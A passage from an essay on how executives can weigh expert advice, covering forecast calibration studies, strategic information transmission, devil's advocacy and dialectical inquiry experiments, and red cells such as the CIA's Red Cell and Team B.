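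Easy questions could also explain the good results. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), the same researchers examined 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and converted the words for likelihood in 2,013 of them into numbers. They again found very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence. Forecasts highlighted as key judgments were as good as the rest. The analysts' most certain forecasts discriminated less well than their less certain ones, the opposite of what we would expect if easy questions explained the success.

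The other 1,609 forecasts, or 44 per cent, used language too imprecise to convert into numbers. Counting them all as 50 per cent would still leave the whole set much better than guesswork. But an executive who receives an imprecise forecast can't tell how much weight to give it or score it later.

### Officials who were too sure

Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports the opposite fault. Friedman surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials attending advanced courses at four defence colleges. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. This produced 63,130 judgments.

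Statements that officials gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. When officials claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 per cent of them would have done better by giving every statement a 50 per cent chance.

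They generally gave higher probabilities to the statements that were more likely to be true, but they were overconfident, and 96 per cent of them would have scored better if they had been less certain on every question. Those who used ODNI's words instead of numbers were also overconfident. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68 per cent of the time.

Some officials, chosen at random, first spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. They scored 0.274 on average, against 0.291 for the others (lower is better). That is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, but they still did worse than people who always say 50 per cent. About 91 per cent of the improvement came from greater caution. Each official took only one survey, so the experiment did not measure how long the effect lasts.

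The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that whichever statement they were shown was true. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others for the chance that ISIS had killed more. Across 280 such questions, the two average answers added up to 110 per cent instead of 100. An executive can run the same check by asking one adviser how likely a ceasefire is to hold and another how likely it is to collapse.

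Friedman recommends treating a judgment of 90 per cent as closer to 60 per cent, whether it is one's own or an adviser's. An executive who had done this with the Canadian analysts would have made their forecasts much worse. The officials gave quick answers to survey questions on many subjects, while the analysts wrote about the regions they specialised in and had their work reviewed by managers and often colleagues. The difficulty of the questions may matter too, since people are usually more overconfident on hard ones, but nobody has given both groups the same questions.

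Friedman summarises smaller studies of US intelligence, which also found no single pattern. In one, 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation were very overconfident at first but improved over the years. In another, 99 forecasts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others. An executive therefore needs the record of the office that briefs her. She should also be warier of a figure an official gives her in person than of one in a reviewed paper.

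### Training, teams and selection

Forecasting tournaments offer better evidence on how to improve accuracy, because their organisers could randomly assign people to different methods. From 2011, ODNI's research agency, IARPA, sponsored a tournament among five university groups, which the Good Judgment Project won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the tournament's first two years, which included 199 questions.

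Some forecasters worked alone and others in online teams, where they shared news and criticised one another's reasoning. Some in each group took about 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. After the first year, the researchers put the best 2 per cent, whom they called superforecasters, into five teams of 12.

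Mellers and colleagues use a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. Halving their results for the second year puts them on the same scale as the other scores above:

| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Team, no training | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Team, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
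| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Working in a team helped more than training did, and training made little difference to teams in the first and last weeks. But Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, examined 494,552 forecasts over three years and found that just an hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year. Overall, forecasters were overconfident by about 3 percentage points, and teams and training together reduced this to 1.

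The superforecasters were more accurate in the first week of a question than untrained people working alone were in the last week. The researchers did not choose the superforecasters at random, so some of their advantage may have come from working with other excellent forecasters. Luck alone is an unlikely explanation, because people who had only been lucky in the first year would have slipped back towards the average in the second, and the superforecasters did not. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers 743 participants in the same tournament, also reports that skill was surprisingly consistent over time. Better forecasters tended to have greater cognitive ability, more political knowledge and more open minds.

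An executive can't easily test her advisers' open-mindedness, but she can use their past scores. The tournament suggests that selecting people by such scores may improve accuracy more than training everyone. It doesn't show how a government office would change if it selected analysts this way. The volunteers received the same small payment however well they predicted, and their careers weren't at stake. Analysts whose promotion depended on their scores might avoid hard questions or keep useful information from their rivals.

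### What scores leave out

Most of these forecasts concerned the near future. In the data that Friedman and colleagues used, people made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. The Canadian forecasts covered about a year at most. Good scores over such periods are little evidence that an adviser is right about China's economy in 2040, and the executive will have left office before anyone can check.

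Forecasts of rare events are hard to score, even when they cover the near future. If one adviser gives a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear accident each year and another gives 2 per cent, the executive would need several hundred comparable cases to learn which is right. Until then, their Brier scores would be almost identical. Yet the second adviser thinks the danger is twice as great, which could justify spending twice as much on prevention.

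Scoring also favours questions with clear answers. The tournament's organisers could write questions whose answers anyone could check later, but intelligence analysts have to address what their readers ask. About 20 per cent of the numerical forecasts in the first Canadian study had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst had not defined the event precisely enough. Requiring every forecast to name an event and a date would help, but it could draw attention away from important questions that do not fit that format, such as whether an ally is losing trust in the government.

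Advice can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose an adviser says that a dam has a 70 per cent chance of failing this winter, and the executive has it repaired. The dam holds, and the adviser gets a Brier score of 0.49, much worse than the 0.25 he would have got for saying 50 per cent. A scorekeeper who ignored the repair would penalise him for a useful warning. The adviser could instead have forecast a 70 per cent chance of failure if nobody repaired the dam, but nobody can score that forecast once the repairs are done.

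Executives choosing between options need conditional forecasts of what would follow from each, but only the option they choose will produce a result to score the forecast against. Mandel and Barnes began with 3,881 judgments and did not score the 15 per cent that were conditional or the 25 per cent that explained events instead of predicting them. Scoring would also have been little use against Curveball, because his claims about mobile weapons plants described the present and the truth came out only after the invasion.

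### From better forecasts to better decisions

The tournament researchers and the Canadian team measured the accuracy of judgments, the third of the four outcome levels. They did not measure whether the forecasts changed executives' decisions. Most readers could not have used the Canadian analysts' numbers, because the numbers did not appear in the finished reports. According to fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, research shows that policymakers often ignore predictions.

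In theory, numbers could help with some decisions. Suppose an executive can spend $3 million to protect a port from a storm that would otherwise do $10 million of damage. If the protection works completely and she cares only about the average cost, she should buy it when the chance of the storm is above 30 per cent. She can decide easily if the forecaster calls the storm "very likely" or "very unlikely". But "unlikely" covers everything from 20 to 45 per cent, so she cannot tell which choice is cheaper. A number from a well-calibrated forecaster would settle the matter. If he was as overconfident as the officials in Friedman's survey, his number could lead her to make the wrong choice, and with more confidence than if he had said "unlikely".

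Researchers could test this by giving executives the same briefing with words, with numbers, or with numbers and the adviser's past scores, and then comparing their choices. It would be particularly useful to learn whether executives rely less on an adviser after seeing his poor record. Researchers cannot answer these questions from Kennedy's case. Gray believed his wording had made a disastrous decision possible, but Kennedy had other advisers and political reasons to act, and he might have gone ahead even if Gray had told him the chance of success was 30 per cent.

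## Devil's advocates and competing advisers

An executive who cannot check a briefing can sometimes get another expert to attack it. The critic may have the time, access and expertise she lacks, so she only has to judge an argument between two people who understand the evidence. Goldman's novice already has two rival experts to listen to, but an executive usually has to arrange for the second one. She can order somebody to argue against a proposal, ask for a complete rival plan, or bring together advisers who already disagree.

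### What a biased adviser can credibly report

Suppose a minister has to decide how much of a $100 million fund to spend on flood repairs. The amount she would consider right is equally likely to be anything from nothing to the whole fund. Her chief engineer knows that amount, but she knows he always wants her to spend $10 million more. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between what she spends and what that person wants her to spend.

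If she believed whatever figure he gave, he would add $10 million to the truth. If she took $10 million off, he would add $20 million, and so on. She therefore can't rely on any precise figure. Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that an adviser in this position can credibly report only a range in which the truth lies.

Here the engineer can credibly tell her only whether the right amount is above or below $30 million. She then spends the middle of the range he reports, which is $15 million if the amount is below and $65 million if it is above. He has no reason to lie about this. When the right amount is exactly $30 million, he would like her to spend $40 million, which is $25 million from either of her choices. When the right amount is lower, he prefers $15 million, and when it is higher, he prefers $65 million.

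The cut-off comes from a formula that Wolitzky (2024) derives in *Lecture 4*, part of a course at MIT. Let the fund run from 0 to 1, let b be the adviser's bias and let a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on be the boundaries between ranges. Then

aₙ₊₁ = 2aₙ − aₙ₋₁ + 4b

which means that each range must be wider than the one below it by 4b. With a bias of 0.1 the difference is 0.4, so the two ranges have widths of 0.3 and 0.7. The engineer could credibly use three ranges only if his bias were under about $8.3 million. At $25 million or more, he could tell the minister nothing she should believe.

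| How the minister decides | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Spends $50 million whatever he tells her | 0.083 |
| Asks whether the right amount is above $30 million | 0.031 |
| Lets the engineer choose the amount | 0.009 |

Asking him removes 63 per cent of the loss she would suffer without any advice. But she would do better to let him decide, because he would then use everything he knows and would almost always overspend by $10 million. In this example, letting him decide remains the better choice until his bias reaches about a third of the fund. This is a reasonable argument for completed staff work, provided the executive knows that her staff want nearly the same thing she does. If she has misjudged the engineer and his bias is really $40 million, letting him decide is worse than ignoring him.

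A biased adviser can be more informative about questions in which he has no stake. In Wolitzky's example, a seller has two goods and his customer will buy at most one. The customer should ignore any claim that both are excellent, but she can believe the seller about which is better, since he earns the same from either. Hearing which is better raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds, and the customer gains as well. The minister could likewise ask her engineer which of two bridges is weaker, if he doesn't mind which one she repairs.

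### When rivals bring out the truth

Advisers can support many of their claims with evidence, such as a test result or a contract, that they can hide but cannot easily forge. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between advisers with a stake in the decision brings out all such evidence.

Milgrom and Roberts find that competition among advisers may be unnecessary when the decision-maker is shrewd and knows both what information exists and what the adviser wants. For example, suppose a company head is thinking of buying a factory, and an adviser who wants the purchase shows her only the seven good inspection reports out of ten. If she knows that there are ten and that he wants the purchase, she doesn't need a second adviser. She can assume that the other three are bad, because otherwise he would have shown them to her.

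An executive who depends on a briefing often doesn't know how many reports there are, so an adviser who wants a purchase to go through can leave out three bad ones. If a second adviser has the same file and wants to stop the purchase, he will show her those three, and she needs much less prior knowledge or cunning. This works only if the two advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed. If both earn a bonus when the purchase goes through, neither will mention the bad reports, and a third adviser with the same bonus won't help. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that in many situations the decision-maker needs both competing advisers and her own scepticism.

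The opponent also needs access to the evidence. Nobody in Washington who doubted Curveball could question him, so if Powell had told an official to argue against the mobile plants, that official could only have pointed out how little the CIA knew. The executive must also be able to recognise the evidence when she sees it, which Powell had difficulty doing with the aluminium tubes. An opponent helps her most when he can point to something that she or a trusted aide can check, like a travel record that places the witness in another country.

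Opposing advisers are less reliable when they offer no evidence for their claims. Wolitzky shows that if two advisers both know the truth, an executive could in theory get them to report it by threatening to do something they both hate whenever their reports differ. He doesn't claim that this is realistic. Honest experts often disagree, and the executive would also have to live with the consequences of carrying out the threat.

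The same reasoning lies behind proposals to have AI models debate each other in front of a human judge.

### Three ways to arrange disagreement

A devil's advocate criticises a proposal but does not have to offer an alternative. The name comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 began assigning someone to argue against each candidate for sainthood, for example by disputing the miracles. In dialectical inquiry, which the management researcher Richard Mason introduced in 1969, a second person or team prepares a full counter-plan based on different assumptions, and the two sides debate. The management researcher Richard Cosier considered the need for an alternative plan the fundamental difference between the two methods, and suspected that executives could get most of the benefit without one.

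In the earlier example of the health service that had to replace ten ambulances, a devil's advocate would attack the staff officer's claim that new ones will last eight years. In a dialectical inquiry, a second officer would assume they will last seven and prepare a complete plan to lease. That takes more work, but it gives the executive a second plan she could choose.

Multiple advocacy relies on people who already disagree. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, the political scientist Alexander George (1972) proposed that presidents turn quarrels between departments into a balanced debate. He gave the executive three tasks. She must make sure somebody argues for each option worth considering. She must make up for differences in the advocates' resources, since a department with a large analytical staff and easy access to the president can win with a weaker case. She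 must also watch for breakdowns in the process. George identified nine types of breakdown in past American decisions about intervention and escalation.

A busy president can't do this alone, so George wanted the national security adviser to do it as a "custodian-manager", which officials usually call an honest broker. George thought that the custodian should not also advise the president on policy, defend existing policy in public, guard the president's personal power or carry out decisions. Each of these roles would give the adviser a reason to favour one side.

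Larry Summers had this conflict of interest when he both advised Obama on the stimulus and controlled which options went into the memo. A custodian in George's sense would have kept Romer's $1.2 trillion option in the memo, along with Summers's objections to it.

The weak point in George's plan is that a custodian with no other role may lack the influence to do the job. Cabinet members listen to a national security adviser partly because the president asks for the adviser's opinion. If an official only arranges debates, the secretary of defence might send a deputy or settle the matter with the president in private.

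### Experiments with business cases

In the typical experiment, groups or individuals read a case about a company and recommend a strategy. Some get only a staff expert's recommendation, while others also get a devil's advocate's critique of it or a counter-plan. These cases have no known right answer, so researchers generally have judges rate the quality of the recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Most of these results therefore belong to the second outcome level.

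Schwenk's *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (1984) comes closest to the position of an executive with a finished briefing. People read or watched an expert's proposal alone, with a devil's advocate's critique, or with a counter-plan (dialectical inquiry). The critique reduced the influence of the expert's report on their final recommendations, but the counter-plan did not. People who read the critique also thought of more strategic alternatives than those who read the proposal alone or with a counter-plan.

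Schwenk also included a group that had no help. On one measure, the number of alternatives for particular departments of the company, this group did better than those who read the devil's advocate's critique and those who watched either the expert or the debate on video. A devil's advocate may help partly by undoing the narrowing of options that a staff recommendation causes. Most studies lack a group without help, so they can't show how large that part is.

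Researchers argued for years over whether devil's advocacy was better than dialectical inquiry, which challenges a plan with a counter-plan. Schwenk (1989), in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, pooled the studies to settle the dispute and reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same work. Schweiger had also found signs that results could depend on the order in which people saw the material, so there is reason to doubt small differences between the two methods. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, reported that both methods had outperformed an unchallenged expert in past research. In their own experiment, groups with a devil's advocate considered more solutions and chose a better one than groups with a counter-plan or an expert alone.

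Schweiger and his colleagues used a tougher comparison, groups that talked until they reached a consensus. In a 1986 experiment with students, both forms of conflict led to better recommendations than consensus did. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) then compared groups with their own members working alone. Groups that used either form of conflict made better recommendations than their best member had, while the consensus groups did no better than their average member.

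In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) also tested fast-rising middle managers, who used one of the three approaches several times. The devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry groups again made significantly better decisions than the consensus groups and reported rethinking their own assumptions more. The two methods did equally well. Practice improved decisions and shortened the time they took under all three approaches.

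The benefit of devil's advocacy may depend on who takes part. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, 1994) sorted people into 25 groups by cognitive complexity, roughly how many distinctions a person draws when thinking about a problem. Devil's advocacy led to better assumptions overall than dialectical inquiry. But in groups of people who scored low on complexity, it led to worse recommendations than any other combination of method and complexity level, and a few members dominated the discussion. Perhaps these groups could criticize a plan but, without a counter-plan, could not devise a better one. This finding rests on only about six groups, because the 25 were split among four combinations.

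### When each adviser holds different facts

In nearly all of these experiments, every member of a group read the same material. Real advisers know different things, which is largely why an executive calls them together. A method that only helps people think harder about facts they share may do little to bring out a fact that one adviser has kept to himself.

Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, tested this with 84 students in 28 groups of three. Each group worked through four choices, such as which of three applicants to hire. There were 15 facts about each option, but each member saw only nine of them. In the first three tasks, the researchers dealt out the facts so that the best option looked poor to everyone:

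| Option | All the facts together | What each member saw |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 good, 3 neutral, 3 bad | 3 good, 3 neutral, 3 bad |
| B | 6 good, 3 neutral, 6 bad | 6 good, 1 neutral, 2 bad |
| C | 6 good, 6 neutral, 3 bad | 4 good, 2 neutral, 3 bad |

Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Researchers can score A as the right answer because at least 18 of 20 people who saw all the facts in a pilot study chose it.

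Half of the groups discussed the three options freely. In the other groups, each member argued for one option for three minutes, whatever he really thought, and then members swapped options until everyone had argued for all three. This resembles dialectical inquiry more than devil's advocacy, since every option had someone arguing for it.

Groups with devil's advocates mentioned 44 per cent of the facts that only one member knew, against 38 per cent in groups with free discussion. The gap grew with practice and by the fourth task was large, at 1.15 standard deviations. But the groups with advocates did not make significantly better decisions. Across both kinds of group, only 7 per cent of the hidden-profile decisions were correct, when picking at random would have got a third of them right. No group found the best option unless at least one member had preferred it from the start.

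The students had mostly made up their minds before the discussion. When a group began with a clear majority, it chose the majority's preference 91 per cent of the time. The number of scattered facts the students mentioned made almost no difference. With 28 groups, the study had only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized improvement, so advocacy may have helped a little, but it clearly did not solve the problem.

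*Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) reports a more encouraging result from a later experiment, in which each group member held a clue that the others lacked. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion. The researchers warn that the benefit may shrink when the facts everyone shares point more strongly to the wrong answer, as they did for the Munich students.

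An executive might do better than either set of groups, because she can listen to the advocates without having formed a view from one adviser's share of the facts. To benefit, she would have to hear the debate herself. If her advisers debate among themselves and send her the conclusion, she will probably get the view most of them started with.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that assigning someone to disagree could bring the benefits of disagreement. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, people in groups of four exchanged messages on computers to decide on compensation for an injury. All of them favoured a low sum, under $150,000. The messages they read came from a script, in which two people agreed with them and the third either agreed too or argued for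 a high sum. When the third person argued for a high sum, the arguments were always the same, but some participants believed they were the person's own opinion and others believed that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of their original position, possibly because answering the advocate had strengthened their belief in it.

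The second experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), used a management problem and three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that one agreed with the position she had to argue and that another disagreed with it, while the third kept her opinion to herself. All three had about the same effect, and people who faced a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than people who faced any of them. Being asked to argue a position apparently removed the advantage of sincere dissent, even when the advocate believed her case and everyone knew it.

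Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone playing a part because they can't hope to persuade her. If so, an executive can ruin sincere dissent by giving the dissenter the title of devil's advocate. This seems to have happened in the debates over Vietnam. George cites an account by James Thomson, a former official, of the "domestication" of devil's advocates under President Johnson. The best known was George Ball, the second-ranking official in the State Department, who sincerely opposed the escalation. His colleagues could listen to him, attribute his objections to his role, and carry on.

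Nemeth's results are consistent with the experiments with business cases. Schwenk and others compared an assigned critic with no critic, while Nemeth compared an assigned critic with a sincere one. If nobody disagrees with a plan, an executive may still gain from appointing a critic. But Nemeth counted and rated thoughts and solutions, and did not measure whether the participants reached a more accurate answer, and people who consider both sides of a case will sometimes abandon a sound opinion.

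Sincere and assigned dissent may also work best together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, had groups of three divide money between two alternatives over several rounds, to see whether they would keep backing a losing one. In some groups the members had agreed beforehand, and in others they had not. Only the groups that both disagreed at the start and had a devil's advocate held back. This may be because a formal role gives a member who already has doubts permission to press them.

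The Church has moved toward the sincere dissent that Nemeth favors. It gave up the traditional post of devil's advocate in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited criticism from the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud and believed it. It heard his criticisms and decided they were irrelevant.

### Time, tempers and acceptance

Opposition makes people less committed to the final decision. In Schweiger's study, groups of middle managers made better decisions through devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry than through consensus discussion, but the managers accepted those decisions less readily. Waddell and colleagues found more personal ill feeling in groups with a devil's advocate and recommend the method only for teams already used to criticising one another's ideas.

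In online groups, the drawbacks of structured conflict can outweigh its benefits. In *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches*, Fjermestad (2005) found that dialectical inquiry led to no better decisions than a consensus approach. Its users thought they had examined the problem more deeply, but they were less willing to accept the decision or work together again.

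This matters more when the advisers have to carry out the decision. A minister who hears two economists argue about an interest rate doesn't need either of them to like the outcome. A company head who lets her sales and production directors attack each other's plans must then get both to cooperate on one plan, and, as Nutt's experts found, winning the argument is not enough to secure that cooperation. She can limit the damage by choosing critics from outside the departments that will do the work, but those critics will know less about it.

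Debate also takes time, though the experiments give little idea how much. Stone and colleagues found that groups took longer with a devil's advocate than with a counter-plan, and the middle managers got faster with practice. George expected multiple advocacy to come under the most strain in crises, when balanced debate would be most valuable. An executive who wants to use any of these methods in an emergency should have her staff practise on routine decisions first.

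### From case exercises to real decisions

*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies from fifty years of research. The experiments, mostly with students, favour devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies, mostly with practising managers, favour dialectical inquiry. One explanation is that managers facing a real choice need an alternative to switch to, which dialectical inquiry provides. Another is that a case study has no comparison group, so an organisation that debated a counter-plan and was pleased with the outcome can't tell what it would have done without the debate.

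Fjermestad also noticed that the experiments leave out leadership. Their groups decide by consensus or by vote, but an executive listens and then decides for herself. George had made a similar complaint in 1972 about a study of 58 simulated budget committees, each with three Harvard business students. The study tested only unanimity and majority rule. George thought that a leader with the final word might keep the benefits of conflict without the deadlock, since the members would not have to agree. That is plausible, but a leader can also spoil the debate, because advisers who know which way she leans may argue for that side. The experiments could not show this effect, since the students had no boss to please.

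A student who plays devil's advocate for half an hour loses nothing by it, but an adviser who attacks a colleague's plan may need that colleague's support next month, and the colleague may take revenge. George's notes include a case in which such risks seem to have kept the president from being asked whether the US should keep its biological weapons. Hardly anyone outside the US Army wanted to keep them, and support within the Army came mainly from the branch that specialised in them. Still, according to the political scientist I. M. Destler, whom George quotes, neither the secretary of defence nor the secretary of state would accept the political consequences of recommending a change. The question reached Richard Nixon only after the White House began ordering departments to study the options on chosen subjects, and he renounced the weapons.

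On paper, that government had all the rival interests that multiple advocacy requires. But the departments preferred keeping the peace with each other to arguing in front of the president, and they argued only after an order from above.

In *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002), thirty years after his first article, George helped review how his proposal had fared. The review concludes that practices associated with multiple advocacy had improved decisions and exposed avoidable errors, and that devil's advocacy had helped somewhat despite serious difficulties in carrying it out. However, presidents had applied multiple advocacy so unevenly that it was hard to evaluate, and George was not a neutral judge of his own proposal. The experiments with middle managers are better evidence that organised opposition improves reasoning, although the managers' decisions were hypothetical.

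The easiest step for an executive is to find out who already disagrees with a plan before assigning anyone to argue against it. If a department has objected, she can ask it to present its case and evidence to her in person, without calling it a devil's advocate. If nobody objects, an assigned critic is worth having for a large decision, especially when the staff have brought her a single recommendation. She should give the critic access to the file the staff used, because without it he can only question their logic.

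## Red cells and other separate review teams

A devil's advocate usually has to keep working with the people whose plan he attacks. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *Red Team*, the security researcher Micah Zenko says that officers at a military headquarters may spend 16 to 20 hours a day together on a single objective. Anyone who questions it is challenging everybody around him. An executive can avoid this problem by giving the job to a separate team, commonly called a red cell or red team. The colour comes from military exercises in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States (*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025).

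These teams differ in who staffs them, what evidence they see, who sets their questions, who reads their work and whether anyone has to reply. They also do at least three different jobs. In the invented case of Norland, whose navy may be about to mine a strait, an executive could ask for any of these:

| Job | Instruction to the team | What she can use the answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine an adversary | You command Norland's navy. How would you close the strait? | A list of moves to guard against |
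| Argue an alternative | Make the best case that the mines are for an exercise. | Objections to put to her analysts |
| Re-analyse the evidence | Here is the whole file. How likely is a closure? | A second estimate to weigh against the first |

A team can do the first job with some imagination and a little knowledge of the adversary, but it needs to see everything the original analysts saw to do the third.

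A team's name doesn't reliably indicate what it does. The British defence ministry's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) distinguishes red teams from red cells. *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (Gerber, 2026) uses "red cells" for teams that imitate the enemy and "red teams" for those that examine their own side's reasoning, but the CIA's Red Cell has done both.

### The CIA's Red Cell

Around midnight on 12 September 2001, the CIA's director, George Tenet, decided to set up a group of contrarians. He asked them to "tell me things others don't", according to a magazine account reposted by the blog Isegoria. The CIA's inspector general later found that the agency's main group of counterterrorism analysts had produced only one piece of alternative analysis before the attacks. The analysts said they had not had time for more.

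The first members were junior and senior CIA analysts, an analyst from the National Security Agency and a CIA case officer. By design, none of them was an expert on terrorism, and only one specialised in the Middle East. They combined existing reports in new ways and wrote three-page memos. In "The View from Usama's Cave", for example, they speculated about what Osama bin Laden might be thinking. A former member says in WORLD's *Red Cell insider* that the group worked only on terrorism for about a year, until Tenet extended its remit to everything the agency covered. It has stayed small, and analysts from other agencies have sometimes joined it for a tour, as Clement describes in *The Early Years of Intel Integration*.

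BizTechReports' *How Red Cells Shed Light on Blindspots in the Strategic Planning Process* describes President George W. Bush as a keen reader of the memos, though a business website is thin evidence. There is no sign that anybody had to reply to them. Marchio (2023) explains in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* that the memos were meant to provoke thought, not to give an authoritative assessment. Philip Mudd, a senior manager in the CIA's counterterrorism centre, had no objection to what the group wrote, but he always asked what he was supposed to do with it.

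This kind of work is hard to score. Marchio cites a Red Cell report of 13 March 2003 on how the US might exploit the idea of sending Saddam Hussein into exile. It was number 107, which suggests about six reports a month since the group began. Another followed on 18 March, the day after Bush had given Saddam 48 hours to leave Iraq. Saddam stayed and the invasion went ahead, so events never tested what the group had written. The topic was at least one the president had to think about that week, but no public account seems to trace a decision by Bush to a Red Cell memo. Mudd's question is a fair one to ask any team that writes about possibilities.

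### Team B

In 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, asked President Ford for a competing analysis of Soviet strategic weapons because it believed US agencies were underestimating them. William Colby, who then ran the CIA, put the board off. His successor, George H.W. Bush, agreed in 1976. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1993) points out that this was an election year in which Ford faced a strong challenge from the right of his own party.

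There were really three B teams. One examined Soviet air defences, another the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet objectives. They had good access. At its first meeting, in August 1976, the objectives team learned that it would have a library of documents and could ask for more or arrange to see officials, according to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976).

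The fullest review is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). The committee thought outside review was legitimate and found that the two technical teams had clearly been useful and had real exchanges with the agencies' analysts. The team on Soviet objectives had few such exchanges. The committee found that the choice of its members had "predetermined" the outcome, and that it spent much of its effort attacking old estimates, although the board and the CIA's director had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the new one. The agencies made the problem worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents. Someone then leaked a garbled version to the press.

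Team B's report is dated December 1976. Ford, who had authorised the exercise, had lost the election a month earlier and could do little with it. The committee rejected a newspaper's claim that the team had turned the official estimate around by 180 degrees. The team may have influenced opinion more than it influenced the estimate. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote in 1978 that its view of Soviet aims had gone "from heresy to respectability" in about a year.

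The committee declined to judge who had been right. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can assess the quality of two opposing arguments without asking which is true. He said the official estimates had first predicted that the Soviets would not try to build as many missiles as the US, then that they would probably not build many more, and then that they would not seek decisive superiority. If he was right, the estimates had repeatedly understated the Soviet buildup and deserved criticism. But Team B also claimed that the Soviet Union was building its forces to fight and win a nuclear war. A large stock of missiles is weak evidence for that, because a government that feared an attack might have built just as many.

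People still disagree about the episode. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprinted parts of the report with a sympathetic introduction, which includes criticism of analysts' past practice of looking at each Soviet weapons programme in isolation. Marchio calls the report a "lengthy polemic".

### How a team chosen for its views adds a slant

Suppose the agencies think there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival is seeking nuclear superiority. The president appoints a second team of people known to think the danger is greater, and they answer 70 per cent. If he averages the two estimates, he moves to 50 per cent but has learned nothing, because this team would have said about 70 whatever was in the files. If he does this every year, always picking people more worried than the agencies, he will overestimate the danger every year.

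Moynihan argued that the board wanted to know why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it was reasonable to pick members who disagreed with them. He added that people who dislike a panel's findings will always call it biased. His argument supports using Team B as a critic, but does little to support treating its conclusion as a second estimate. A biased critic can still find a real mistake, which others can then check. This may be why the panels on missile accuracy and air defence did so well.

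The committee wanted outside panels to represent a broad range of opinion. Wallop preferred several competing teams, each making the best case it could from the evidence. Either approach would reduce the slant, but Wallop's would still leave the executive to judge between experts, which was her original problem. The WMD Commission also favoured contrarian teams, but thought Team B was flawed because it could only argue for a harder line than the agencies took. It wanted teams that would sometimes argue for a softer one.

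### Four estimates of one compound

In the spring of 2011, President Obama had to decide whether to act on signs that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) describes the discussions using published accounts. The CIA officer leading the search put the chance that bin Laden was there as high as 95 per cent, most people said about 80, and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60. A red team gave the lowest figure, 30 or 40 per cent. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion" and settled on roughly fifty-fifty. He later called it "a 55/45 situation" in a television interview quoted by The Washington Times.

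Friedman and Zeckhauser think he was too pessimistic. The average of 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent is 69 per cent. They also argue that the red team's estimate of 40 per cent should have counted for less than the others, because the team was told to read the evidence sceptically. Without that estimate, the average rises to 78 per cent.

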